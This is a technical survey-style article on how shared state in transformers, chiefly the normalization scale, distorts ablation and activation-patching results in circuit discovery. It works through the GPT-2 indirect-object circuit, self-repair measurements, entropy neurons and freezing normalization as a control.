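# Shared global state as a confounder in ablation-based circuit discovery

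## Circuits, ablation and the state that components share

Circuit discovery is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. A researcher picks a behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and looks for the small set of parts that produces it. Usually, the researcher removes one part and runs the network again. If performance falls, the researcher concludes that the part computes the behaviour or some step of it.

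This inference can fail because the parts of a network depend on shared quantities. Removing one part can disturb those quantities for all the others, and performance may then fall for reasons that have little to do with what the missing part was computing. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) ranks causal claims in five levels, from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability (a probe can extract the information), an effect of intervening, a contribution specific to the task, and a mechanistic role. A drop in performance after removal reaches the third level, but the claim that a part "computes" a behaviour belongs to the fifth.

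### Components and circuits

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture of present-day language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the token, and each layer adds its output to the running sum.

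Two kinds of component add to the stream, attention heads and MLP blocks. An attention head moves information between positions. It gives each available token a weight, with the weights summing to one, and adds a weighted mixture of what it extracts from those tokens. An MLP block (a small feed-forward network made of individual neurons) works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. It then turns the logits into probabilities.

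Because the outputs add up, a component in layer 10 can use what a component in layer 2 contributed. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output can enter another's input. A circuit is a subgraph that accounts for a given behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit operationally as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. They stress that the circuit one finds depends on how one defines the graph, selects the edges and measures success.

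The best-known circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, picks the name "Mary" to continue a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They measured the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one, which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples. They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. The Name Mover Heads, at the end of the chain, attend from the last position back to "Mary" and copy that name towards the output. One of them is head 9.9 (head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero). Researchers have four standard procedures for measuring how much head 9.9 matters.

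### Four procedures applied to one head

Ablation is the bluntest method. To ablate head 9.9, researchers run the model on the Mary sentence, replace the head's output, let everything after it run as usual, and compare the new logit difference with the old. The replacement may be zero, an average, a value from another input or a learned constant, and the choice affects the result. Wang and colleagues found zeros noisy, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. They instead used an average over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. This average preserves the information that the head is supplying a name but removes which name it is.

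Activation patching takes the substitute output from a particular second run. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought the underlying idea to language models in a study of gender bias. In the running example, one runs the model on "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to" and records the output of head 9.9. One then runs the Mary sentence, replaces the head's output with the recorded one, and lets the later computation proceed. If the logit difference falls, the head was carrying something that differs between the two sentences. The test cannot detect anything the sentences share, such as the grammar or the fact that a name comes next.

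The procedure also works in reverse, by restoring the Mary value of head 9.9 in a run on the Alice sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the forward version noising and the reverse version denoising, and they warn against treating the two as symmetric. Noising tests whether the head is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. If two heads each suffice to produce the name, noising either one alone changes nothing, because the other still produces it. If the model needs both heads, denoising either one alone changes nothing.

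Between head 9.9 and the output of GPT-2 small lie three MLP blocks and the 24 heads of layers 10 and 11, all of which recompute after a patch. Activation patching alone therefore leaves it unclear, as *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) points out, whether a head influenced the logits itself or did so by changing a component further on. Path patching separates the two. Wang and colleagues carry it out in four runs:

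1. Run the model on the Alice sentence and record all activations.
2. Do the same for the Mary sentence.
3. Run the Mary sentence again with head 9.9 at its Alice value and every other head held at its recorded Mary value, and save what arrives at a chosen receiver, here the final residual stream.
4. Run the Mary sentence once more, insert the saved value at the receiver, and read off the logit difference.

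With the final residual stream as receiver, path patching showed that the three Name Mover Heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) strongly supported the right answer, while heads 10.7 and 11.10 worked against it. The added complexity of path patching is worthwhile because plain activation patching can miss some of these heads. When Zhang and Nanda (2023) tried to rediscover the same circuit by plain activation patching in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, with the logit difference as the metric, they detected only one of the three Name Mover Heads.

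All of these procedures need at least one fresh run for every component they test. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Attribution patching avoids the sweep by using a gradient. Write *a* for the output of head 9.9 on the Mary sentence, *a*′ for its output on the Alice sentence and *L* for the logit difference. The estimated effect of the patch is

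(*a*′ − *a*) · ∂*L*/∂*a*

with the gradient taken on the Mary run. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield this estimate for every component at once. The price is an assumption that the rest of the model responds in a straight line. That assumption fails badly where, for instance, an attention weight is already so close to one that small changes do nothing but a large change would.

Automated methods build circuits from such measurements. ACDC repeatedly deletes the edges with the smallest patching effects, and several later methods rank edges by gradient estimates. An error in a single component's score can therefore cause a wrong inclusion or omission in the finished circuit.

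### Total and direct effect

The procedures differ in what they allow to change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, state the difference in the notation of causal inference. Let *u* be the input, *Z* the output of the component, *Y* the logit of interest and *M* all the other variables in the model. The expression do(*Z* = *z*′) means that the researcher sets *Z* to the value *z*′ by force, whatever the earlier computation would have produced. Then

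total effect = *Y*(*u* | do(*Z* = *z*′)) − *Y*(*u*)

direct effect = *Y*(*u* | do(*Z* = *z*′, *M* = *m*(*u*))) − *Y*(*u*)

where *m*(*u*) stands for the values that the other variables take in the undisturbed run. The total effect is the whole change in the output once everything downstream has recomputed. The direct effect is the part that reaches the output through no later head or MLP block. Ablation and activation patching measure the total effect, attribution patching approximates it, and path patching to the final stream aims at the direct effect. Whatever travels through later components makes up the indirect effect.

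Removing a component can have a smaller total effect than direct effect, even though removal can also disrupt whatever depends on that component. A toy model by McGrath and colleagues shows how. Let the output be *y* = *x* + *f*, where *x* normally equals the input *u* and *f* is the contribution of a later component. In one version, *f* always equals −*x*, so the later component erases whatever the earlier one wrote. In another, *f* is zero when *x* has its normal value and *u* when it does not, so the later component acts as a backup. In both versions, setting *x* to zero has a direct effect of −*u* and a total effect of zero. In the 7-billion-parameter language model they studied, direct and total effects correlated poorly in all but the late layers.

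Just before computing the logits, a transformer divides the final residual stream by a number σ that it computes from that same stream. The definition of the direct effect does not specify whether σ is among the "other variables" held fixed. McGrath and colleagues hold it fixed, so the logits become an exact sum of contributions, and the direct effect of replacing *a* with *a*′ is (*a*′ − *a*) divided by σ and multiplied by the model's fixed output weights. Wang and colleagues recompute both the normalization and the MLP blocks, so their direct effect includes any change in σ and any path that runs through an MLP. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) describes another variant, which swaps the component's output in the stream immediately before the final normalization. Two groups can therefore report different direct effects for the same head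 without either having made a mistake.

### Shared state as an unintended mediator

The number σ is one example of shared state, a quantity that many components affect and on which nearly all later components depend. Four kinds come up repeatedly:

- The normalization scale is the number by which the operations LayerNorm and RMSNorm divide the residual stream before a component uses it, so that a change in one component's output can rescale the input of every later one.
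- Massive activations are a few coordinates of the residual stream, typically at the first token, with values far larger than all the rest.
- An attention sink is a token, again usually the first, that receives much of the attention weight while contributing little content.
- Position signals tell the attention heads where in the text each token stands.

In causal inference, a confounder is a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome, which is a narrower meaning than many researchers would have in mind if they said that shared state confounds an experiment. For example, an early head that detects the repeated name "John" might make head 9.9 more active and also, by a separate route, raise the score of "Mary". Someone who only recorded activations would see head 9.9's activity and the score rise together, and might credit head 9.9 with the whole increase.

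Intervention removes this problem. In the causal graph, the operation do(*Z* = *z*′) deletes every arrow leading into *Z*. The researcher now sets the value of *Z*, so no earlier variable can affect both *Z* and the outcome. McGrath and colleagues remark that neural networks suit this method unusually well, because researchers know the whole causal graph, including every parameter, and can read or set any variable. Ablation therefore has no confounders in the textbook sense.

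Shared state is downstream of the component. Head 9.9 adds its output to the residual stream, which determines the normalization scale. The scale affects every later component, and those components determine the logits. The scale is therefore a mediator, a variable on a path from cause to outcome. Ablating head 9.9 deletes the arrows into the head but leaves the arrows out of it, so the measured total effect is correct. It is a mistake to read that total as the effect of passing along a name, because it also includes the head's effect through the normalization scale.

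Path patching in its general form looks like the natural remedy. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, tie it to what the causal literature calls a path-specific effect. They take a two-layer residual network whose output is *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*) + *x*) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x* and give each occurrence of the input its own label:

*f*₁(*f*₀(*x*₃) + *x*₂) + *f*₀(*x*₁) + *x*₀

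Each label now stands for one path, and one can feed a different input into any path while leaving the others alone. But the method only separates paths that appear in the graph. In their experiments, the normalization in front of a head counts as part of that head, so the scale has no node. If *f*₁ begins by normalizing its input, changing *x*₃ also changes the number that divides *x*₂, and two paths that are separate in the graph affect each other inside *f*₁. Elhage and colleagues had already described the scale as a variable reweighting of all the paths that pass through a given normalization, but they set it aside for most of their analysis.

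The word "confound" is currently used for all of this and for other problems too. Huang applies it to a flaw in the intervention itself. GPT-2 mixes the outputs of all heads in a layer before adding them to the residual stream, so code that blanks out a head-sized slice after the mixing removes part of every head's output without fully removing any head's. On a copying task with GPT-2 small, the scores from this faulty ablation had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Fixing the code solves that problem, but shared state remains a problem even when the code is correct. From here on, "confounder" means an unintended mediator of this kind.

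### Overstated, understated or real

An ablation can overstate a component's role by damaging shared state. If removing head 9.9 shifts the normalization scale, later components that have nothing to do with names receive inputs of the wrong size, and their failures count towards the score of head 9.9. Generic damage is hard to exclude even in careful work. Huang selected the five heads whose correct ablation hurt copying most and tested them on fresh examples. Removing one of them lowered log-probability by 0.412 nats on average (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit), against 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. Huang also tested whether removing the selected heads hurt copying more than an unrelated arithmetic task, by a wider margin than expected for random heads. The evidence for this was weak at first (p = 0.078) and weaker in a larger run (p = 0.274). The heads clearly matter to the model,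 but it is unsettled whether they matter to copying in particular. Huang did not track any shared quantity, so how their removal causes the damage is also unknown.

The risk is greater when a researcher tests a whole circuit by ablating everything outside it. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) observes that this pushes the model far from its normal operating conditions, and that how far depends on which components are kept, in ways unrelated to whether they form the circuit. A poor score may therefore be caused by the ablation rather than by a wrong choice of components.

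An ablation can also understate a component's role, because the rest of the model adjusts. When Wang and colleagues removed all the Name Mover Heads together, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads took over the copying, and head 10.7, which had been reducing the logit difference, began to increase it. McGrath and colleagues measured this self-repair across a set of factual prompts. It was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

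Such compensation can run through shared state as well as through particular backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 small, ablating the main heads makes the known backup heads more important, and that 81% of this increase remained with the normalization scale held at its undisturbed value. Rescaling therefore contributed about a fifth of the increase in this case.

Ablation can both overstate and understate what a single component does, because the component's effects along different routes can have different signs. Among the components that attribution patching had most seriously missed, Kramár and colleagues found two whose direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects. Something downstream cancelled most of those direct effects. A total effect near zero is therefore poor evidence that a component does nothing.

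The measured effect may also be real because the component's function is to set the shared state. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of components that manage the residual stream, such as neurons that seem to delete what other layers have written to free up room. A component that maintains an attention sink or writes a massive activation would be similar. Removing it would harm performance on the Mary sentence, but through a variable that every other task also uses. Li and Subramani (2026) raise the general worry in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that a component may be critical for one task only because it is critical for every task. Such a component is uninformative about how the model picks a name, even though its effect is not an artefact.

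Ordinary patching cannot distinguish these cases. Heimersheim and Nanda give a related example in which component A affects the output only through B, and another in which A affects the output directly while B reads A and adjusts the strength of the signal. The two look identical under activation patching.

For this reason, showing that an ablation effect passed through shared state is not enough to call it "spurious". The same would be true of a component whose function is to set the normalization scale. One also needs evidence about whether, in the unablated model, the component's output moves the shared quantity as it varies over ordinary inputs, and whether the behaviour depends on that movement. If zeroing head 9.9 drives the scale to a value that no real sentence produces, the resulting damage is weak evidence of how the model handles real sentences. If the scale moves with the head's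 output in normal use and later components need it to, the route through the scale is part of the mechanism.

Some cases fall in between. A head might add nearly the same vector on every input, and later layers might have adapted during training to the size of the residual stream with that vector included. Removing the head would then harm performance because the model depends on it, even though the head plays no part in choosing Mary over John. Whether it belongs in the circuit depends on whether the researcher wants to list what the behaviour requires or explain how the model arrives at the answer.

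## How removing one component rescales the others through normalization

Nearly all current language models normalize the residual stream before each attention layer, before each MLP block, and before computing the logits. An ablation that changes the residual stream's scale can therefore affect components that never used the ablated component's output.

### Division by a shared number

Two formulas are in common use. For a residual stream *x* with *d* coordinates, LayerNorm computes

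LayerNorm(*x*) = γ ⊙ (*x* − μ)/σ + β, where σ = √((1/*d*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − μ)² + ε)

Here μ is the average of the coordinates, γ and β are learned vectors, ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm, which the LLaMA models use, leaves out μ and β:

RMSNorm(*x*) = γ ⊙ *x*/σ, where σ = √((1/*d*) Σ *x*ᵢ² + ε)

Only the division by σ is a problem. Subtracting μ, multiplying by γ and adding β are the same operations on every input, so they can be merged into the weight matrices on either side without changing the model's output, as Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. The division can't be merged, because σ takes a new value at every token position of every input. It is also nonlinear, since doubling *x* doubles σ and leaves the result unchanged. Because σ depends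 on all the coordinates of *x*, changing one contribution to the stream can rescale all the others.

Normalization divides by σ, which is the length of the stream apart from a constant factor (for LayerNorm, the length after subtracting μ). Suppose one head writes 4 into the first coordinate of a two-coordinate stream and another writes 3 into the second. The length is √(16 + 9) = 5, so a later component that reads only the second coordinate receives 3/5, or 0.6. Deleting the first head reduces the length to 3, so the later component receives 3/3, or 1. Its input rises by 67%, although it never read anything the deleted head wrote.

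A real residual stream adds up far more contributions, so deleting one usually changes the scale much less. If the deleted contribution is at right angles to the rest and accounts for a fraction *f* of the squared length, the remaining contributions grow by a factor of 1/√(1 − *f*). In the example *f* is 0.64, whereas an *f* of 0.04 gives a factor of only 1.02, which is still large enough to matter.

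Contributions need not lie at right angles, and an ablation may put something in place of what it removes. If *r* is the stream and Δ the change that the ablation makes to it, the new squared length is

‖*r* + Δ‖² = ‖*r*‖² + 2⟨*r*, Δ⟩ + ‖Δ‖²

Deleting a contribution that points the same way as the rest of the residual stream shortens the stream considerably, so normalization enlarges everything that remains. Deleting one that points strongly against the rest lengthens the stream and shrinks the others. Replacing a contribution with an unrelated one of similar size may leave the length almost unchanged.

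The effect of a deletion also depends on what else is in the stream. Had the second head written 1 instead of 3, deleting the first would have raised the later component's input from 0.24 to 1. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call this kind of dependence an interaction effect and prove that it disappears when everything after the component is affine (a linear map plus a constant). Division by the length is not affine, so normalization could produce an interaction even if no attention head or MLP block followed.

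Interactions in real models can be large. For head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that restoring the head's clean output in a run with three unrelated names raised the logit difference by 2.575, while removing that output from the clean run lowered it by only 0.294. They did not measure how much of the gap came from normalization and how much from later heads and MLP blocks.

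### An equation for the last layer

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that the normalization scale can offset an ablation by itself. They had expected attention heads and MLP layers to do nearly all of the self-repair. Early work, including that of McGrath and colleagues, had also looked for the cause in components that recompute their outputs after an ablation.

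Their argument starts from the simplest case, a head in the last layer of a model with parallel attention. In such a model, the attention heads and the MLP block of a layer work side by side on the same input, so only the final normalization and the output weights come after this head. Let *r* be the final residual stream, *S* its scale, and *L* the direction in the stream that raises the logit of the correct next token. With the linear parts of the normalization merged into the weights, the logit in the undisturbed run is

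logit = ⟨*r*, *L*⟩/*S*

The ablation changes the head's output by Δ*H*, and this changes the scale from *S* to *S*′. The new logit is

logit′ = ⟨*r*, *L*⟩/*S*′ + ⟨Δ*H*, *L*⟩/*S*′

Rushing and Nanda measure direct effects at the original scale, so the change in the head's direct effect is ΔDE = ⟨Δ*H*, *L*⟩/*S*. Substituting *S* · logit for ⟨*r*, *L*⟩ and *S* · ΔDE for ⟨Δ*H*, *L*⟩, and then subtracting the old logit, gives

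Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) · logit + (*S*/*S*′) · ΔDE

The first term comes from rescaling the model's original logit. It can be large even when the head contributed little, because the whole logit is usually much bigger than one head's share. The second term is the head's lost contribution, slightly rescaled.

If the ratio *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, the logit is 15 and the change in direct effect is −0.3, the first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.3) = −0.306. The logit changes by only −0.006, so rescaling hides 98% of the loss. A researcher who looked only at this logit would conclude that the head does nothing for the token. With a ratio of 1.03, the logit would rise by 0.141, and a helpful head would appear harmful. With a ratio of 0.98, it would fall by 0.594, about twice the head's real contribution.

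These results depend on where zero lies on the logit scale. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the first term of the equation. Rushing and Nanda therefore shift the logits at each position so that their mean is zero.

### The experiments behind the equation

Under the equation, self-repair occurs only if the ablation reduces the scale, which the mathematics does not guarantee. Rushing and Nanda expect a reduction because the outputs of different components tend to be correlated, so a head's output often points partly along the rest of the stream, while its replacement probably will not. This alignment should be most common where the head strongly supports the correct token, since other components are then likely to support it too.

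They tested the prediction on L11H2 (head 2 of layer 11) in Pythia-160M, a small open model with parallel attention. They chose this head because it shows the phenomenon well. They ablated it over one million tokens of the Pile, the model's training data, and kept the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. The ratio *S*/*S*′ exceeded one on 90.66% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from unrelated text (resample ablation), on 98.75% when they used its average output, and on 100% when they used zeros. This order is expected from the formula for the squared length, because zero ablation puts nothing back, an average is usually shorter than the outputs it averages, and a resampled output can restore much of the length.

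The percentages measure how often the scale fell, not by how much. Zero-ablating another last-layer head in the same model shortened the residual stream by around 5%, a ratio of about 1.05 that would add nearly 0.8 to a logit of 15. Zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even where the head had been supporting that token, and in this layer normalization is the only possible cause. For one last-layer head in GPT-2 small, zero ablation changed the scale much more than the other methods did, but for another head all three changed it by similar amounts.

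Rushing and Nanda had picked these heads as illustrations, so they measured more broadly to estimate the effect's importance. For each head in several models, they defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect. From this they subtracted the changes in direct effect of all later attention heads and MLP layers, and attributed the remainder to the final normalization. On each of the top 2% of tokens, they divided this remainder by the head's original direct effect. They clipped the results to between 0% and 100% and averaged them. The average was close to 30% in many layers of most of the models.

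This calculation is the source of the often-repeated claim that normalization explains "possibly 30%" of self-repair, but it gives a share of the head's direct effect, which is not the same as a share of the self-repair. Clipping can also raise the average. If normalization offset 50% of the direct effect on half the tokens and added 50% to the loss on the other half, the average would be zero, but the clipped average would be 25% because negative values count as zero.

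Rushing and Nanda clipped the values because some direct effects are so close to zero that the raw ratios were uninterpretable. They describe the result as directional and point out that it could instead partly reflect repair from normalization exceeding the head's whole direct effect on about 30% of tokens. The figure is good evidence that repair through normalization is common, but it would be a mistake to use it as a correction factor and add 30% to a particular head's measured effect.

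### What later work found

Later measurements confirm that the final normalization scale matters but show that it cannot explain self-repair in general. Baroni and colleagues computed the direct effects of the attention heads in GPT-2 small with the scale held fixed and again with it recomputed, and the results differed by 49% of the average effect. This figure is the average error divided by the average effect, rather than an average of many unstable ratios, so it does not need clipping.

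*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides the compensation for lost retrieval heads (heads that fetch an answer from earlier in the text) into three parts: other heads stop suppressing the answer, backup components respond, and the final normalization rescales the result. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, compensation restored 0.97 logits, including 0.51 from backup components. Reduced suppression and normalization together supplied the other 0.46, so normalization accounted for less than half of the compensation.

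Rescaling can also make unrelated heads look like backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that holding the scale fixed made its method better at separating the known backup heads of GPT-2 small from the other heads, raising its score from 0.941 to 0.983, where 1 is perfect separation. The other heads had seemed to gain importance after the ablation, but that gain disappeared on average when the scale was fixed, so it had come from the scale.

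Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested whether normalization could account for self-repair when nothing is deleted. Their models judged whether a statement was true or false, and in each model one or two neurons carried about half of the verdict. They moved each of these neurons' activations towards its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and then past it. As they did, some later neurons that had opposed the verdict began to support it.

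If the intervention had changed only the final scale, it would have multiplied every later neuron's contribution by the same positive factor, which cannot change a contribution's sign. The factor also did not track the strength of the intervention. On false statements in Gemma-2-9B, it stayed between 1.080 and 1.103 while one neuron's contribution grew from 0.62 to 2.73. For the three neurons that Ahmad and colleagues examined in detail, one in each of three models, rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change, and in half of the comparisons it predicted a change in the wrong direction.

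This does not contradict Rushing and Nanda, because a swap and a deletion affect the length of the stream differently. Pushing a neuron far past its normal value adds a large contribution instead of removing one. On true statements in Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest intervention lengthened the stream enough that normalization shrank everything else to 0.890 of its previous size. Ahmad and colleagues limit their conclusion to interventions of this kind and say that deletion still needs a control for scale.

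*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a related pattern in language models, in which each layer partly reverses what the previous layer added. Normalization is a plausible cause, since attention and MLP blocks receive normalized input and have no access to the residual stream's norm. But the reversal is less complete than this explanation predicts, and it also appears in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which place their normalization differently.

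### Neurons that work through the scale

In the experiments described so far, the change in scale is a side effect of the intervention, but for some components it appears to be the main function. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies entropy neurons in the last MLP layer, which have unusually large output weights but almost no direct influence on which token the model predicts. They write mainly into directions of the residual stream that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. Their output increases the norm of the residual stream, which raises the scale that normalization divides by and brings all the logits closer together.

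Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, once with the final normalization scale free to change and once with it fixed. The two results were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, but differed greatly for six entropy neurons. In some cases, only a small fraction of the effect remained with the scale fixed. They found entropy neurons in several model families, including the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2.

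Replacing a neuron's activation with its average preserves its typical contribution to the length of the residual stream and removes only its variation across inputs. The change in loss therefore shows that the model uses that variation, so the neuron's effect through the normalization scale is part of the mechanism here. These neurons lower the model's confidence, which reduces the loss when the model would have been wrong and increases it when the model would have been right. Holding the scale constant would remove this real effect and make the neurons look unimportant.

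### Which measurements a rescaling changes

If an ablation changes only the final scale, it multiplies every logit by the same factor, *S*/*S*′. It therefore also multiplies the difference between any two logits, the most common metric in circuit discovery, by that factor.

The logit difference is usually less sensitive to this rescaling than a single logit. In the earlier example, a head contributes 0.3 to a logit of 15. Suppose that logit is for "Mary", the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3.56, and the head contributes nothing to "John". With a ratio of 1.02, rescaling adds only 0.07 to the difference, so removing the head lowers it by about 0.23. Most of the head's contribution is therefore visible in the difference, while rescaling hid nearly all of it in the single logit. The advantage shrinks when the two tokens' logits are far apart. Rushing and Nanda note that the same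 ratio changes a difference of 10 logits by 0.2, which is still sizeable compared with the direct effect of a typical important head.

A rescaling factor above one also sharpens the output distribution, making the leading token more probable. The model's loss then falls if the correct token's logit is above the probability-weighted average of all the logits, and rises if it is below. An ablation can therefore appear to improve or harm a model's predictions merely by making it more or less confident.

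Multiplying the logits by a positive number preserves their order, so rescaling does not change the ranking of the tokens, accuracy based on the top-ranked token, or the sign of a logit difference. LayerNorm is a small exception because β adds a fixed amount to each logit that the scale does not multiply, and this could decide a near-tie. Consistent with this, when Stolfo and colleagues ablated entropy neurons in LLaMA2, the model's confidence changed but its top prediction seldom did. Accuracy is still a poor replacement for the logit difference in most circuit work, because it also misses real effects that are too small to change the top-ranked token.

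### Rescaling in the middle layers

The same division happens before every attention layer and MLP block, where its effects are harder to predict. An attention head turns the normalized stream at the current position into a query, and the normalized stream at each available position into a key and a value. The score for a token is the dot product of the query and that token's key. The scores determine how much attention each token receives, and therefore how much of its value the head copies.

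If an ablation changes the scale only at the current position, it multiplies all of the head's scores by the same factor. Attention becomes more or less concentrated, but the same token still receives the most. A change at the other positions can alter which token receives the most attention. Suppose that two tokens have scores of 10 and 9.6. If the second token's key grows by 5% and the first token's does not, the second score becomes 10.08 and the head now attends most to the second token. Ablating a component at every position usually changes the scale by a different amount at each one, so both effects can occur together.

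MLP blocks have a similar weakness. A neuron typically adds a fixed bias to its weighted input, and the scale affects the input but not the bias. For example, a neuron that activates only when the sum is positive is inactive with a weighted input of 0.98 and a bias of −1. If its input grows by 5%, the sum becomes 0.029 and the neuron switches on. The disturbance is then no longer a uniform rescaling, because it has changed what the neuron writes to the stream, and it can also change the top-ranked token.

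Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) developed a theory of this problem in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*. They begin with heads that need only one kind of information. A head that attends to the previous token, for example, needs to know where each token stands and does not need to know what the token is. Without normalization, such a head could read the position from its own set of directions in the stream and ignore everything else. With normalization it receives

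*x*_position / ‖*x*_position + *x*_type + …‖

so information about the type of token changes the strength of the position signal. Menary and colleagues prove that the only way to avoid this interference is for each kind of information to have a constant length and to lie at right angles to all the others. A trained model may come close to this arrangement on ordinary text. Deleting a component can break it, because the information that the component supplied no longer has its usual length. Menary and colleagues did not study ablation, so this application of their theory is an inference.

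The theory predicts that a head which puts nearly all its attention on one token will tolerate small disturbances and then fail suddenly. If its top two scores are *w*₁ and *w*₂, both positive, and the disturbance changes the lengths of the corresponding keys by small fractions κ₁ and κ₂, the head switches to the second token when

*w*₁/*w*₂ < (1 + κ₂)/(1 + κ₁)

Menary and colleagues call this switch circuit collapse. If both keys change by the same fraction, the right-hand side equals one and the head's choice does not change.

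They tested how much disturbance a model can tolerate by training a small transformer to do addition and adding random noise to the lengths of its queries, keys and values. Noise of only 1% in all layers reduced accuracy by roughly 10%. Heads with widely spread attention appeared to cause most of this loss, while the concentrated heads were stable at that level. Collapse was much rarer, affecting 1% of concentrated attention patterns at 11% noise, or at 7.5% and 5.5% noise in two variants of the model.

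These thresholds are higher than the 2% to 5% shifts in the examples from Rushing and Nanda, which suggests that ablating a single head will not often make a concentrated head switch tokens. The comparison is rough because the addition model is small and random noise differs from an ablation in ways that could matter. For example, an ablation may change many keys by similar amounts, and the shared part of the change cannot cause a collapse. But removing many components at once could change the scale far more than removing one head does.

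Disturbances in the middle layers also complicate the earlier estimates, because Rushing and Nanda's 30% and Ahmad and colleagues' 4.5% concern only the final normalization. If an ablation rescales the input of a later MLP block and so changes the block's output, Rushing and Nanda's method counts the change as self-repair by that block. Some of what looks like an active response by later components may therefore have started as a change in scale.

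## Freezing normalization or removing it from the model

Researchers have two ways to stop an ablation from rescaling the rest of the model. They can freeze each normalization scale at its value from the run without the ablation, or they can fine-tune the model until it works without dividing by a scale. Freezing needs no training and works on almost any transformer. Fine-tuning removes the problem permanently, but the researcher then studies a slightly different model.

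### Reusing the recorded scale

Baroni and colleagues describe freezing as the most common way of dealing with LayerNorm in interpretability research. For head 9.9 and the Mary sentence, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the Mary sentence and save the scale σ at every normalization layer and token position.
2. Run the sentence again with the head ablated or patched. Wherever the model would compute a new σ, divide by the saved one.
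3. Let everything else recompute as usual, including attention weights and MLP blocks, and compare the logit difference with that of the first run.

In the earlier two-coordinate example, deleting the first head raised a later component's input from 0.6 to 1, but with the length frozen at 5, the input stays at 0.6. In the last layer, freezing sets the ratio *S*/*S*′ in Rushing and Nanda's equation to 1, so the logit changes by exactly the head's direct contribution.

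In the notation of McGrath and colleagues,

frozen effect = *Y*(*u* | do(*Z* = *z*′, σ = σ(*u*))) − *Y*(*u*)

where σ stands for all the scales in the model and σ(*u*) for their values in the undisturbed run. The frozen run tells the researcher how the output would change if the head's output changed but no divisor did. Backup heads can still respond, so the result is not a direct effect. It leaves out any influence that needs the scale to move. Subtracting the frozen effect from the total effect gives the missing part, which is the difference that the change in scale makes once the head is gone.

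Freezing also creates an unnatural state, because a frozen divisor no longer guarantees that every component receives an input of standard length. If the deleted contribution was at right angles to the rest of the stream and made up a fraction *f* of the stream's squared length, the frozen input has √(1 − *f*) of its usual length. For an *f* of 0.04 that is 98%, which is probably harmless. For an *f* of 0.64 it is 60%, and later components may never have received such an input during training. Freezing is therefore safer when ablating a single head than when ablating everything outside a circuit.

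*Conditional Co-Ablation* directly tests whether freezing helps to find the right components. The researchers looked for backup heads in GPT-2 small by ablating each of 141 attention heads twice, first with the three Name Mover Heads in place and then with them removed. A head's score is how much its effect on the output grows when the Name Mover Heads are removed. The eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified should rank near the top. The measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head outranks a randomly chosen other head.

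To check whether rescaling was distorting these scores, the researchers recorded every LayerNorm's scale and mean in the unablated run and reused them in the ablated runs. They first replayed the recorded values without ablating anything, which reproduced the original logits to within 0.001.

Freezing the scale raised the AUC from 0.941 to 0.983, as noted earlier. Of the 1,064 pairs that match one of the 8 backups with one of the 133 other heads, the number ordered wrongly fell from about 63 to about 18. The average growth of the other heads fell from −0.001 to −0.030, so rescaling had been hiding a decline in their importance. The backups kept most of their growth, so rescaling had obscured them rather than created them. Freezing the means as well gave an AUC of 0.978, no better than freezing the scale alone, which is unsurprising because subtracting the mean is a linear operation.

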